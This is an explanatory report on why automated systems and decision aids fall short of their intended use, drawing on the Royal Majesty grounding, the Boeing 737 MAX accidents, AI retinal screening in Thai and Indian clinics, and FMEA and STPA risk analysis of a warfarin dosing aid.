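# Why automated systems fall short of their intended use: surprises, misuse and over-reliance

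## What intended use means, and three ways systems depart from it

Automation is a device or program that does all or part of a task that a person did or could do. Examples include a hospital infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a chosen distance behind the car ahead, and an aircraft's autopilot. A decision aid is automation that alerts a person to something or recommends what to conclude or do. For example, radiologists use software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and many cars have a lamp in the wing mirror that lights when another car is in the blind spot. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and issues an instruction to climb or descend when one comes too close.

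The intended use of a system is the task, users and conditions for which its developer designed and tested it. A developer might build the mammogram software for screening images of adult women, with a trained radiologist who also examines the areas left unmarked. If a clinic's radiologist looks only at the marks, the developer's accuracy figures no longer apply to that clinic's patients. The mirror lamp is meant for drivers who still turn to look. TCAS depends on the other aircraft carrying a working transponder (a radio unit that replies to signals from nearby aircraft) and on pilots following its instructions.

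Systems depart from their intended use in three main ways. In an automation surprise, the system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. In changed use, people, often for sensible reasons, use the system for a task or in a setting that its developer did not design it for. In over-reliance, people accept the system's output, or fail to monitor it, when checking would have shown that it was wrong. A single accident can involve all three, as the grounding of a cruise ship did in 1995.

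### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the Royal Majesty left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston, a voyage of about 677 nautical miles. The following night she ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket Island with 1,509 people aboard. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) is the main account of the voyage, published by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB reconstructed the voyage from testimony, logs and equipment tests.

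The ship had an integrated bridge system, which puts navigation information and controls at one console. Its autopilot, made by STN Atlas, steered along a programmed track and corrected for wind and current. The crew had set the autopilot to take the ship's position from a Raytheon GPS receiver, which was accurate to within 100 metres when it had satellite signals.

The cable from the GPS antenna ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where people could kick it or trip over it. About 52 minutes after departure, it separated at the antenna connection. The investigators could not determine why. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, as the cruise line had configured it to do. Dead reckoning estimates a position from the last known one using compass heading and speed.

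The receiver signalled the change only with a series of chirps like those of a wristwatch, lasting one second in all, and the letters DR (dead reckoning) and SOL (no valid satellite solution) on its small screen. Raytheon had provided a switch for a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. In *On Your Watch*, which reconstructs the voyage from the crew's point of view, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) point out that the receiver stood away from the main console, on a chart table behind a curtain, and that the warning letters were about a sixth of the size of the position figures.

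The autopilot should have caught the fault, but it failed to for two reasons. First, Raytheon had designed the receiver to label its positions as GPS whether they came from satellites or dead reckoning, with a separate marker to show when the data were invalid. STN Atlas had not programmed the autopilot to read that marker, because its designers expected a failed receiver to send blanks or a frozen position. Second, the autopilot was designed to sound a loud alarm if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from its own dead-reckoned position. But the receiver was now dead reckoning too, from the same compass and speed log, so the two positions drifted into error together and the alarm did not sound.

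Over the next 33 hours, wind and sea from the east-northeast pushed the ship 17 miles off its track. That is an average drift of about half a knot, far too slow for anyone on the bridge to feel.

The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart matched the console and could not reveal a GPS error. A second receiver, which used the land-based radio system Loran-C, was working throughout and showed the ship's true position at the grounding. The second officer treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with a ship that must by then have been well over ten miles off course. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking. The echo sounder, which measures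 the depth of water under the keel, had an alarm that the officers normally set to 3 metres at sea, but it was still at zero, the harbour setting. At 3 metres it might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably another buoy, marking a wreck some 15 miles to the west. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye, and the GPS and the radar map gave him no reason to doubt it. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy in the lanes. He told the master he had seen it because, he later testified, he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported high red lights to port, which were on Nantucket and not normally visible from the lanes, and later blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged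 both reports but did not act on either. At about 22:20 the ship veered without warning. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away, but the ship ran aground at 22:25.

### Sorting out what went wrong

The switch to dead reckoning was the surprise. It was also a failure mode, a particular way that a system, or a person working with it, can go wrong. Such surprises often lead to a mode error, an action that suits one setting of a system but is taken while the system is in another. Plotting the receiver's figures as satellite fixes was correct only while the receiver was in satellite mode. The NTSB compares this error to one made on an Airbus A320 that hit a mountainside near Strasbourg in 1992. The pilots wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the control unit was in a different mode, so their entry produced a descent of 3,300 feet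 per minute.

Raytheon designed the receiver as a stand-alone device in the mid to late 1980s, when the satellite system was incomplete and navigators commonly used dead reckoning. The receiver's fallback to dead reckoning helped a navigator who was reading its screen, but the same feature hid a fault once the receiver fed an autopilot.

The crew had also changed how they used the equipment. In earlier months the ship's superstructure had sometimes blocked the satellite signals for a few minutes, which made the radar map jump about and set off the position-fix alarm. The officers found by trial and error that the map stayed usable if they changed the autopilot's mode before acknowledging the alarm. This was a workaround, a practice by which users get their work done despite a system's rules or design. The officers also learned from these episodes that bad GPS data came with a loud alarm.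 They began to rely mainly on the alarm to tell whether the receiver was working properly, although it was only a backup to the primary indication, the letters on the receiver's screen.

Over-reliance led to two kinds of error on this voyage. An omission error is missing a problem because an aid did not flag it. The officers made one when they took the alarm's silence as proof that the GPS was working properly. A commission error is following an aid's wrong advice, as the chief officer did when he relied on the map to identify the buoy. Both errors stem from automation bias, which means using an aid's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. The NTSB wrote that the officers were "sailing the map display".

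Complacency is the separate fault of monitoring automation less than its real failure rate calls for. The officers had a partial defense, since the navigation system had been reliable for three and a half years, and a system that almost never fails does not need constant watching. But they went to the chart room every hour to plot the ship's position, and the Loran-C receiver was there. Comparing its position with the one they were plotting would have taken a few seconds each time, and more than 1,500 lives were at stake. The comparison would also have been an independent check, meaning that whatever caused an error would not make the check more likely to miss it. The hourly plot and the position-fix alarm were checks too, but the broken cable disabled both.

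How much the officers were to blame is disputed. The NTSB's probable cause lists their overreliance on the automation, the second officer's failure to act on what he was told, the cruise line's failure to train them, and the poor design of the bridge system. Lützhöft and Dekker think the emphasis is wrong. In their reading, the investigators cite research showing that people monitor reliable automation badly, then fault these officers for doing so. They also argue that a busy officer may not have been able to notice an indication that was available in hindsight. This is convincing for the two small letters behind a curtain. It is less convincing for the last two hours, when lookouts were reporting lights that should not have been there, although even then the second officer gave the GPS as his reason for not acting. Either way, more diligence from the officers would not have fixed the silent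 alarm.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms for how people deal with automation, which later researchers adopted. *Use* means that an operator voluntarily turns automation on or off. Trust, workload and risk all affect use, and individuals differ so much that it is hard to predict. *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, which can result in monitoring failures or biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect of automation that would have helped. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effects on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain.

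False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a condition is present in one case in a thousand, and an alarm detects 99 percent of real cases but also goes off in 5 percent of the others. In a thousand cases it will sound about 51 times, and about 50 of those will be false. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm because it is usually false will still miss the real case. In a mild example of this problem, the crew of the Royal Majesty set the echo sounder's alarm to zero in port because it would otherwise have sounded continuously, and then nobody set it back.

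In human factors, "misuse" means relying on automation too much, but in law and everyday speech it means using a thing outside its intended use. The officers of the Royal Majesty used their navigation system for its intended purpose but relied on it far too much, so they misused it only in the human-factors sense. A doctor who runs an aid built for adult scans on a child's scan, and then checks every result by hand, misuses it only in the legal sense. The remedies also differ, since a clearer label may stop the doctor but would not have helped the officers.

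Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give a definition between the two, in which misuse occurs when people inadvertently violate critical assumptions and rely on automation inappropriately. They also distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, so asking people how much they trust an aid does not show how much they rely on it.

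### Bainbridge's argument

Abuse, in this sense, leaves the operator with a job that nobody designed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had worked out the consequences fourteen years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), drawing mainly on industrial process control. She starts from the designer who regards human operators as unreliable and tries to remove them from the system. Designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating trouble. And a designer who removes the operator still leaves someone to do every task that proved too hard to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designer has given little thought to supporting the person who has to do them.

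Two of those duties matter most, and the first is taking over when something goes wrong. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings back and forth. Physical skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may have become a novice again. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need time to build up a sense of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to do this. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time, and the process is already going wrong and needs more skill than usual to control.

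The second duty is monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies, which tested how long people can watch for rare events, and concludes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. So the designer adds an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log, like the hourly plot on the Royal Majesty, does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

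The designer installed the computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than the operator can. The operator therefore cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this task impossible. It is not obvious why human judgement should be good enough to assess the computer's decisions if it was too poor to make them.

Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Sheridan and Nadler (2006), in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, describe two flights on which this happened. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine, and the autopilot countered the resulting roll until the autopilot reached its limit. The aircraft then fell out of control before the pilot recovered it at 9,500 feet. In 1994 the autopilot on an ATR-72, a smaller airliner,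 countered the effect of ice on the wings until it reached its limit and disconnected. The crew were surprised and could not save the aircraft. Bainbridge advises that automatic systems should fail obviously.

She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person. She suggests a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that isn't feasible, but cautions that unforeseen faults cannot be simulated.

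The argument depends on conditions that do not always hold. Bainbridge grants that operators get plenty of practice where alarms are frequent. Where shutting down is cheap and safe, the system can shut itself down and no one needs to take over. The paper is also short and relies on scattered studies, but later researchers have measured both the lapses in monitoring and the loss of skill. STN Atlas warned of the monitoring problem in its manual for the Royal Majesty's autopilot. It said that a navigator overseeing a faultless system might lose interest, and proposed that a later version automate the overseeing as well.

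### What automation has gained

Collections of accidents give a lopsided picture of automation because they leave out the accidents it prevented. Flying became far safer over the decades in which autopilots and warning systems spread through airliners. Better engines, training and air traffic control share the credit, but few people in aviation would give the automation up. The Royal Majesty had sailed for three years with a receiver accurate to 100 metres, and ran aground on the voyage when the receiver lost its signal. Disregarding automation can also be deadly. Sheridan and Nadler include the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in which a pilot followed air traffic control instead of the instruction from the plane's collision-avoidance system (TCAS).

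An assessor of a particular decision aid can begin by writing down the designers' assumptions about its users and surroundings, such as STN Atlas's assumption that data with a GPS label always came from satellites. The assessor then looks, before release, for failure modes and for situations in which the aid will surprise its operators. Users will change how they work with the aid, so the assessor has to predict those changes and then track them in service. After that, the assessor can measure how far people over-rely on the aid's advice, calculate what a human or machine check would add, and design checks independent of the errors they are meant to catch. The decision whether to accept the aid's output without an independent check comes last, because it depends on all the earlier steps.

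## Stating what a design assumes about its users and surroundings

Every design makes assumptions about the people who will use the system and the conditions they will use it in, but often nobody writes those assumptions down. If the makers of the Royal Majesty's autopilot had written down what they expected a failed GPS receiver to send, someone could have checked that assumption with the receiver's manufacturer.

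An assessor can get most of these beliefs onto one page with six entries.

| Entry | What to write |
|---|---|
| Users | The job and experience of the people who will really operate the system, including the newest of them |
| Training | How long it lasts, what it covers, and what it leaves out |
| Workload | What else the users will be doing at the time, on a bad day as well as an ordinary one |
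| Input quality | Where the data come from, how good they are, and what the system does when they are poor, wrong or missing |
| Signs of failure | Everything the users will see, hear and feel when the system fails, including alarms from other equipment |
| Response | What the users will do about the failure, and how many seconds, hours or days they will take |

An entry should be specific enough that someone could check it and find it false. A visit to a clinic could disprove "a nurse with one morning's training who photographs 20 patients an hour", but not "trained clinical staff", which describes almost any clinic. The assessor should note beside each entry what it is based on (measurements in service, a test with typical users, a regulator's guidance or a guess) and what would happen if it were wrong. Guesses that could lead to a death if wrong should be tested first.

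### Why designers get the entries wrong

Designers commonly assume that automation takes over one task and leaves the rest of the work unchanged. Adaptive cruise control is a counterexample. In *Making Automation Work*, published in Communications of the ACM, the design researcher Donald Norman points out that these systems can speed a car up as it leaves a highway, because there is no longer a car in front. A driver who controls the gap by foot also slows down for the exit, without thinking of the two as separate tasks. The device only controls the gap, so the driver now has to remember the device before exiting. A designer who fills in the workload entry by subtracting the automated task from the old workload will miss this new task.

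The same assumption affected airline training. Through the 1990s David Woods and Nadine Sarter studied how pilots worked with cockpit automation, using surveys, simulator sessions, incident reports and conversations with pilots, instructors and designers. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) call it a myth that an airline that invests more in automation can invest less in human expertise, though they found the belief widespread. Pilots needed new knowledge because their job had shifted towards managing the automation and handling anomalies. Training managers told them that the new systems needed more teaching time than the airlines had. Many airlines taught a basic set of modes and left pilots to learn the rest, including the hardest parts, on their own in service. When teaching methods improved, airlines tended to shorten the course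 instead of training pilots better. A designer who wrote "trained pilot" on the form would therefore have assumed a knowledge of the whole system that many airlines' courses did not provide.

Automation also adds work when people are already busy. When a flight goes wrong, the crew have more to monitor, discuss and decide, and any effort the computer demands comes on top of that. Woods and Sarter call this the escalation principle. An entry giving the average workload is therefore a poor guide to the workload during a failure.

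Designers also make errors because they test in their own conditions. According to Woods and Sarter, developers sincerely believe that they are designing for the user, but they usually organise a project around building the technology and test usability late, when little can be changed. Users then hide many of the mistakes. Pilots and airlines wrote cautionary notes, devised recipes and banned some features in difficult situations, so poor design caused few accidents. This is good for safety, but designers may hear little about what they got wrong.

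Woods and Sarter list explanations that designers gave them for breakdowns between crews and automation. Some said that the system "performed as designed", or that the pilots' behaviour was "erratic", the result of "brain burps". Others said that the system was logical to them and that some people were too old or too afraid of computers to understand it, or that certain countries had trouble with modern technology. Woods and Sarter paraphrase these remarks and do not count them, so the list does not show how common each one was.

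An automated system's design includes an assumption about what the pilot will do. If the pilot does something else, that part of the design has failed, even though it is often true that the system "performed as designed". A designer who calls the pilot erratic has no reason to correct the assumption.

Woods and Sarter accept that some of the designers' excuses describe real pressures. A new aircraft has to be compatible with the previous model. Suppliers offer standard parts, budgets and deadlines are tight, and regulations limit what a designer may do. Pilots come from many cultures and have to fly complicated arrival and departure procedures. Different airlines want different features, so modes accumulate without anyone deciding to make the aircraft complex. The legal climate also discourages change, because a manufacturer that departs from an approved design takes on financial risk. Woods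 and Sarter also warn that blaming the designer instead of the pilot gains nothing. They found trainers asking for simpler systems while designers asked for better training, each group sure that it was doing its best. A written list of assumptions would at least show both groups which problems each was leaving to the other.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than the 737 before it. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up. Boeing countered this partly with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brings the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Boeing wanted the new aircraft to handle like the old one, on which its certification was based. Woods and Sarter had described this pressure for compatibility.

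MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps fully retracted. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from either one was enough to make MCAS push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights the left angle-of-attack sensor read far higher than the right, by about 20 degrees on the first and 59 on the second, and the flight-control software MCAS responded to the false reading.

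The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, describes what Boeing expected of pilots. In a functional hazard assessment, which identifies possible failures and rates their severity, Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the safety requirements would be for equipment, procedures and training. After Boeing decided in March 2016 to extend MCAS to lower speeds, its pilots tested the hazards again in a simulator, and Boeing kept the rating.

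The "major" rating depended on how the pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also assumed that they would then follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer (one that keeps moving by itself). The procedure was to hold the control column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and automatic throttle, set two cutout switches that disconnect the electric trim motor, and trim the aircraft by hand.

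The assumptions listed by the NTSB give the time this would take only as "immediate". The wording came from a flight-test guide issued by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. In it, the FAA told manufacturers to assume that a pilot would act at once to relieve heavy forces on the controls, and so to treat those forces as brief. "Immediate" is a poor entry for the form because testers need a number of seconds to compare with what real pilots do.

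To check the pilots' response, Boeing made the stabilizer in its engineering simulator move as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column grow heavier. Boeing did not simulate a cause for the movement, such as a false sensor reading. In flight, a false reading also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the left and right instruments disagree about airspeed and altitude.

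| Entry | What Boeing assumed or tested | What the accident crews faced |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Pilots without exceptional skill or strength | Airline crews on scheduled flights |
| Training | Pilots know the runaway-stabilizer procedure | The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed |
| Workload | One fault in a simulator | Take-off and climb, with several problems to diagnose at once |
| Input quality | No false sensor reading in the simulator test | One false reading, which set off MCAS repeatedly |
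| Signs of failure | A turning trim wheel, a heavy column and a dropping nose | The same signs, plus the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude alerts |
| Response | Immediate correction, then the procedure | Late or incomplete use of the procedure, or none |

Barshi, Degani and colleagues reconstruct the Lion Air flight from the pilots' side in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*. The captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft lifted off, when a stall is most dangerous, and kept shaking his arms and making a loud noise. The captain called for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not respond. When the captain asked for the written checklist, the first officer had trouble finding it. All this happened before MCAS activated. The crew then retracted the flaps, as they would on a normal flight, which armed MCAS.

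The controls also behaved in a way the pilots could not have predicted. On a 737, pulling back on the column normally stops the trim motor from pushing the nose down. Boeing had disabled that cutoff while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work when a pilot was pulling back. So pulling back would stop a runaway caused by the autopilot but not one caused by MCAS, and the pilots had no way to tell which kind they were facing. This was close to a mode error. The captain countered MCAS 21 times with his thumb switch, apparently without mentioning it, and then handed the controls to the first officer, who did not trim enough. The aircraft dived into the sea.

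The best evidence for Boeing's assumptions comes from the same aircraft's previous flight. A different Lion Air crew had the same sensor fault, and the stick shaker was active throughout the flight. After several nose-down movements, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and the captain turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight. The procedure worked, although the crew did not start it immediately, and they finished the flight trimming by hand.

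The Ethiopian crew had more information because, after the first crash, the FAA had ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms and told pilots to leave the switches in the cutout position. The crew used the switches, but the aircraft was already out of trim and they had to keep pulling hard to hold the nose up. About half a minute before the crash, the electric trim was working again, which suggests that someone had turned it back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. Better instructions had evidently not been enough to make the crew respond as Boeing had assumed.

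Boeing told the NTSB that its assumptions followed FAA guidance and that it used them for all its aircraft. It said the simulator test examined how pilots responded to the movement, regardless of the cause. The NTSB agrees that the assumptions were consistent with the rules, and the FAA had approved the result. Boeing's defence of its process is reasonable, but it is weak where it disregards the cause, because the cause produced most of what the pilots saw and heard.

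The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect the pilots' response. It took no position on how well the pilots had performed. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, described a gap between the assumptions and "the real-world experiences of these crews". The board addressed all seven of its recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to redo the 737 MAX assessments, accounting for every alert that could accompany a failure, and other manufacturers to do the same for their airliners. It also asked for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that show crews which action to take first. In 2002 a joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported that there was no way to estimate how likely human error was with a particular design.

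By the time of the NTSB's report, Boeing had written a software update that added protections to MCAS, and it was revising procedures and training. Congress then changed the law so that, according to the FAA's (2021) summary, the agency may not approve a new or amended aircraft design unless the manufacturer has used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond. This makes the last entry on the form a legal requirement, although people can still disagree about what counts as realistic.

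Other changes have been slower. A committee recommended that manufacturers give airlines the assumptions behind their safety assessments and use the airlines' feedback to check them. The FAA (2022) replied that it would evaluate its existing rules, policy and industry standards, but did not commit to changing them. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body, reviewed the recommendations that followed the crashes. Its review (GAMA, 2023) lists twelve topics that need work, including assumptions about crews, pilot response time and the choice of pilots to stand in for an ordinary crew. GAMA published guidance on that choice, *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025), in December 2025, seven years after the first crash.

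### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Assumptions can also fail without causing a disaster. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the pictures to a specialist, often in batches covering several weeks, and an answer could take up to ten weeks. Google had built a deep-learning system, trained on many labelled photographs, that could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

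In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, researchers tested the system on 25,326 gradable images, meaning images clear enough to judge, from Thailand's national screening programme. It detected 97 percent of the cases that needed referral, against 74 percent for human graders, with slightly more false alarms. These results apply to clear photographs, and the test did not measure how many photographs would be clear in use. This gap is common. The review *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a count of nearly 31 studies of AI screening that left ungradable images out of their results.

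Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics using the system (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). The assumption about input quality was badly wrong. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), nurses scanned dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

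Google had designed the system to reject bad photographs so that it would not guess from them. That was sensible, but a rejection caused more trouble in a clinic than in a laboratory study, where the image is simply dropped from the data. In Thailand, the nurse had to tell the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. The system failed obviously, as Bainbridge advised automatic systems should, but the nurses and patients still had to deal with the failure.

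The form should have covered how the nurses would respond to the system. They were frustrated, especially when they thought that a rejected picture showed a healthy eye. Some spent time retaking photographs or editing them to pass the quality check, and editing could defeat the check's purpose. Beede and colleagues report that most nurses felt able to say whether retinopathy was present, though not how severe it was. Several hoped to improve by comparing their readings with the system's. Others wanted to use its results as proof for doctors who dismissed their judgement.

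The slow connections are a clear case of the replacement assumption. Automating the reading of the images made the appointment depend on the internet connection, because Google's system ran on remote computers and each clinic had to upload its images. Under the old routine a slow upload delayed an email that nobody was waiting for, but now the patient was sitting in the clinic expecting an answer. One nurse said that patients had been there since 6 a.m. and that staff had screened only ten in the first two hours.

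Google's team also found that the system sped up screening when it worked. Emma Beede, who led the fieldwork, said one nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own was "unstoppable" with it. Patients cared more about their experience at the clinic than about whether a person or a machine read the image. The team began designing new routines with local staff, including training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases. It also considered adjusting the model to cope with imperfect images.

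*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a clinical trial that ran alongside the fieldwork. It followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites, with retina specialists re-reading every image. The system detected 91.4 percent of sight-threatening cases and the specialists 84.8 percent, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Google was therefore right to expect specialist-level accuracy outside the laboratory, but wrong in its assumptions about the rooms, the internet connections and what happened after the system rejected an image.

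### What later deployments changed

The largest follow-up comes from southern India, where Aravind Eye Hospitals and their partners had used Google's system to screen more than 600,000 people. Staff there could take up to three photographs of each eye, and if none was gradable they gave the patient drops to widen the pupil and tried again. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 images from 45 sites, taken between 2019 and 2023. Among gradable images, the system rated 97 percent of severe cases as severe and the rest as moderate, which still led to a referral.

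Even with these procedures, the system rejected 20.9 percent of the sampled images as ungradable, about the same share as in Thailand. Expert graders judged 13.1 percent ungradable. The difference is partly due to Google's threshold, which favours accuracy on the images the system accepts. Brant and colleagues note that each institution could have its own threshold. Better lighting would not remove the rest of the difference. The system rejected images from 32.5 percent of patients over 60 but only 14.9 percent of younger ones, possibly because older people more often have cloudy lenses and pupils that do not widen fully.

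Accepting more images has its own risks. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a different system in an Indian community health centre. Human graders found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, but the software rejected only four of those 50. Cataracts were present in 21 of the 50, and the software rejected none of these. It also found only about a quarter of the cases of diabetic macular edema, a sight-threatening swelling at the centre of the retina, though the study does not show that poor images caused the misses.

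Who takes the photograph also seems to matter. In a US study reported by The Hospitalist, 42.5 percent of photographs taken by medical assistants at primary-care sites were ungradable, compared with 14.5 percent of those taken by trained photographers at specialist eye clinics. The patients may also have differed between the two settings, so training probably does not explain the whole gap.

Good evidence supports one of Google's original hopes, that a quick answer would help patients. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a trial in Rwanda in which 51.5 percent of patients who immediately got an AI-supported result went to their referral appointment, compared with 39.6 percent of those who waited for a human grader. Nearly half of the first group still did not go, and faster software cannot do much about that.

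Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* draws similar lessons from the company's own deployments. It warns that good performance in a controlled setting may not carry over to clinics, that adding AI can unexpectedly change scheduling and patient education, and that developers should keep monitoring after launch because patients and conditions change. A mobile service in the Pilbara, a remote part of Australia, has since used the system. ReachMD's *Advancements in Diabetic Eye Disease Screening* (2025) reports that it caught every referable case in the group tested there, with specificity near 95 percent. Google has also partnered with companies in India and Thailand that aim to provide 6 million screenings over ten years.

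A clinic considering joining such a programme can fill in the input-quality entry itself. Its staff could take photographs for a week, using the clinic's own camera and rooms, and count how many the system rejects. The clinic could then ask the nearest eye specialist whether they can see that many extra patients.

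## Looking for failure modes before release, and how much is missed

An assessor can use a written list of assumptions to see where the designers may be wrong about a system's users or surroundings. The assessor then has to work out what could go wrong if an assumption is false, and what could go wrong even if they all hold. Engineers have methods for this, in which a team goes through a system before release and asks at each point how it might fail. Two of the best-known methods use different questions, which are easiest to compare on a single example.

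The example is an aid that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. Too little warfarin leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause fatal bleeding. Every few weeks a pharmacist tests the patient's blood to measure the INR, a number that is higher the longer the blood takes to clot. The aid uses the INR, the current dose and the patient's record to recommend a new dose and a date for the next test. The pharmacist can accept or change either.

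### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is widely used in the aerospace and car industries, and hospitals took it up in the early 1990s. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) sets out the usual steps. An organisation picks a risky process and assembles a team of people who do different jobs in it. The team draws the process as a flowchart and lists the failures that could occur at each step, with their causes and effects. It scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, then recommends remedies, starting with the failures that have the highest numbers.

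For the warfarin aid, a team might score two of the failures like this:

| Failure mode | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slipped decimal point makes the recommended dose ten times too high | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| The aid sets the next blood test two weeks too late | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |

The team would deal with the late blood test first and, if the list is long, might never get to the decimal point error, even though that error could kill someone. *A technology-specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* describes a radiotherapy team that followed up only failures that scored 100 or more, to keep the work manageable. That cut-off would exclude both the late blood test and the decimal point error.

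The ranking could still be right if late tests are common and often end in bleeding, but the scores do not show whether it is, because they are ranks and not amounts. On the likelihood scale used in Shebl and colleagues' study, a 5 meant once every six months, an 8 about once a month and a 9 once every three or four days. Moving from 5 to 8 multiplies the frequency by six, while moving from 8 to 9 multiplies it by about eight. Severity ranks are even harder to convert into amounts, since nobody has fixed how many minor injuries equal one death.

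Shebl and colleagues list further oddities, drawing on earlier work by J. B. Bowles. The thousand possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different numbers. The numbers 60, 72 and 120 can each come from 24 combinations, which may describe failures with little in common. Small disagreements over scores also have uneven effects. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 multiply to 192, as do 8, 3 and 8, but raising severity, the first score, by one point takes the first product to 256 and the second only to 216.

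A team could avoid the problem by multiplying real quantities: the number of failures per year, the fraction the pharmacist misses, and the harm each one does. Shebl and colleagues think that collecting such data for every failure would be too slow and expensive, and would remove the method's main attraction, its simplicity. A cheaper fix is to look at the scores separately. In *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, a study of drug dispensing at a Sri Lankan teaching hospital, the teams discussed remedies for failures that scored high on any one of the three scales, a rule that would have included the decimal-point error because of its severity.

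### System-theoretic process analysis

In FMEA, analysts examine each part or step of a system to find how it could fail. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they examine the commands that one part of a system gives another to find when a command would be dangerous. Leveson and Thomas (2018), who developed STPA, argue in *STPA Handbook* that many modern accidents happen even though every component works as specified. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software was supposed to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected touchdown. Unfolding the legs also produced false touchdown signals, as engineers could have expected, but nobody had put this in the software requirements. The software treated the false signals as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

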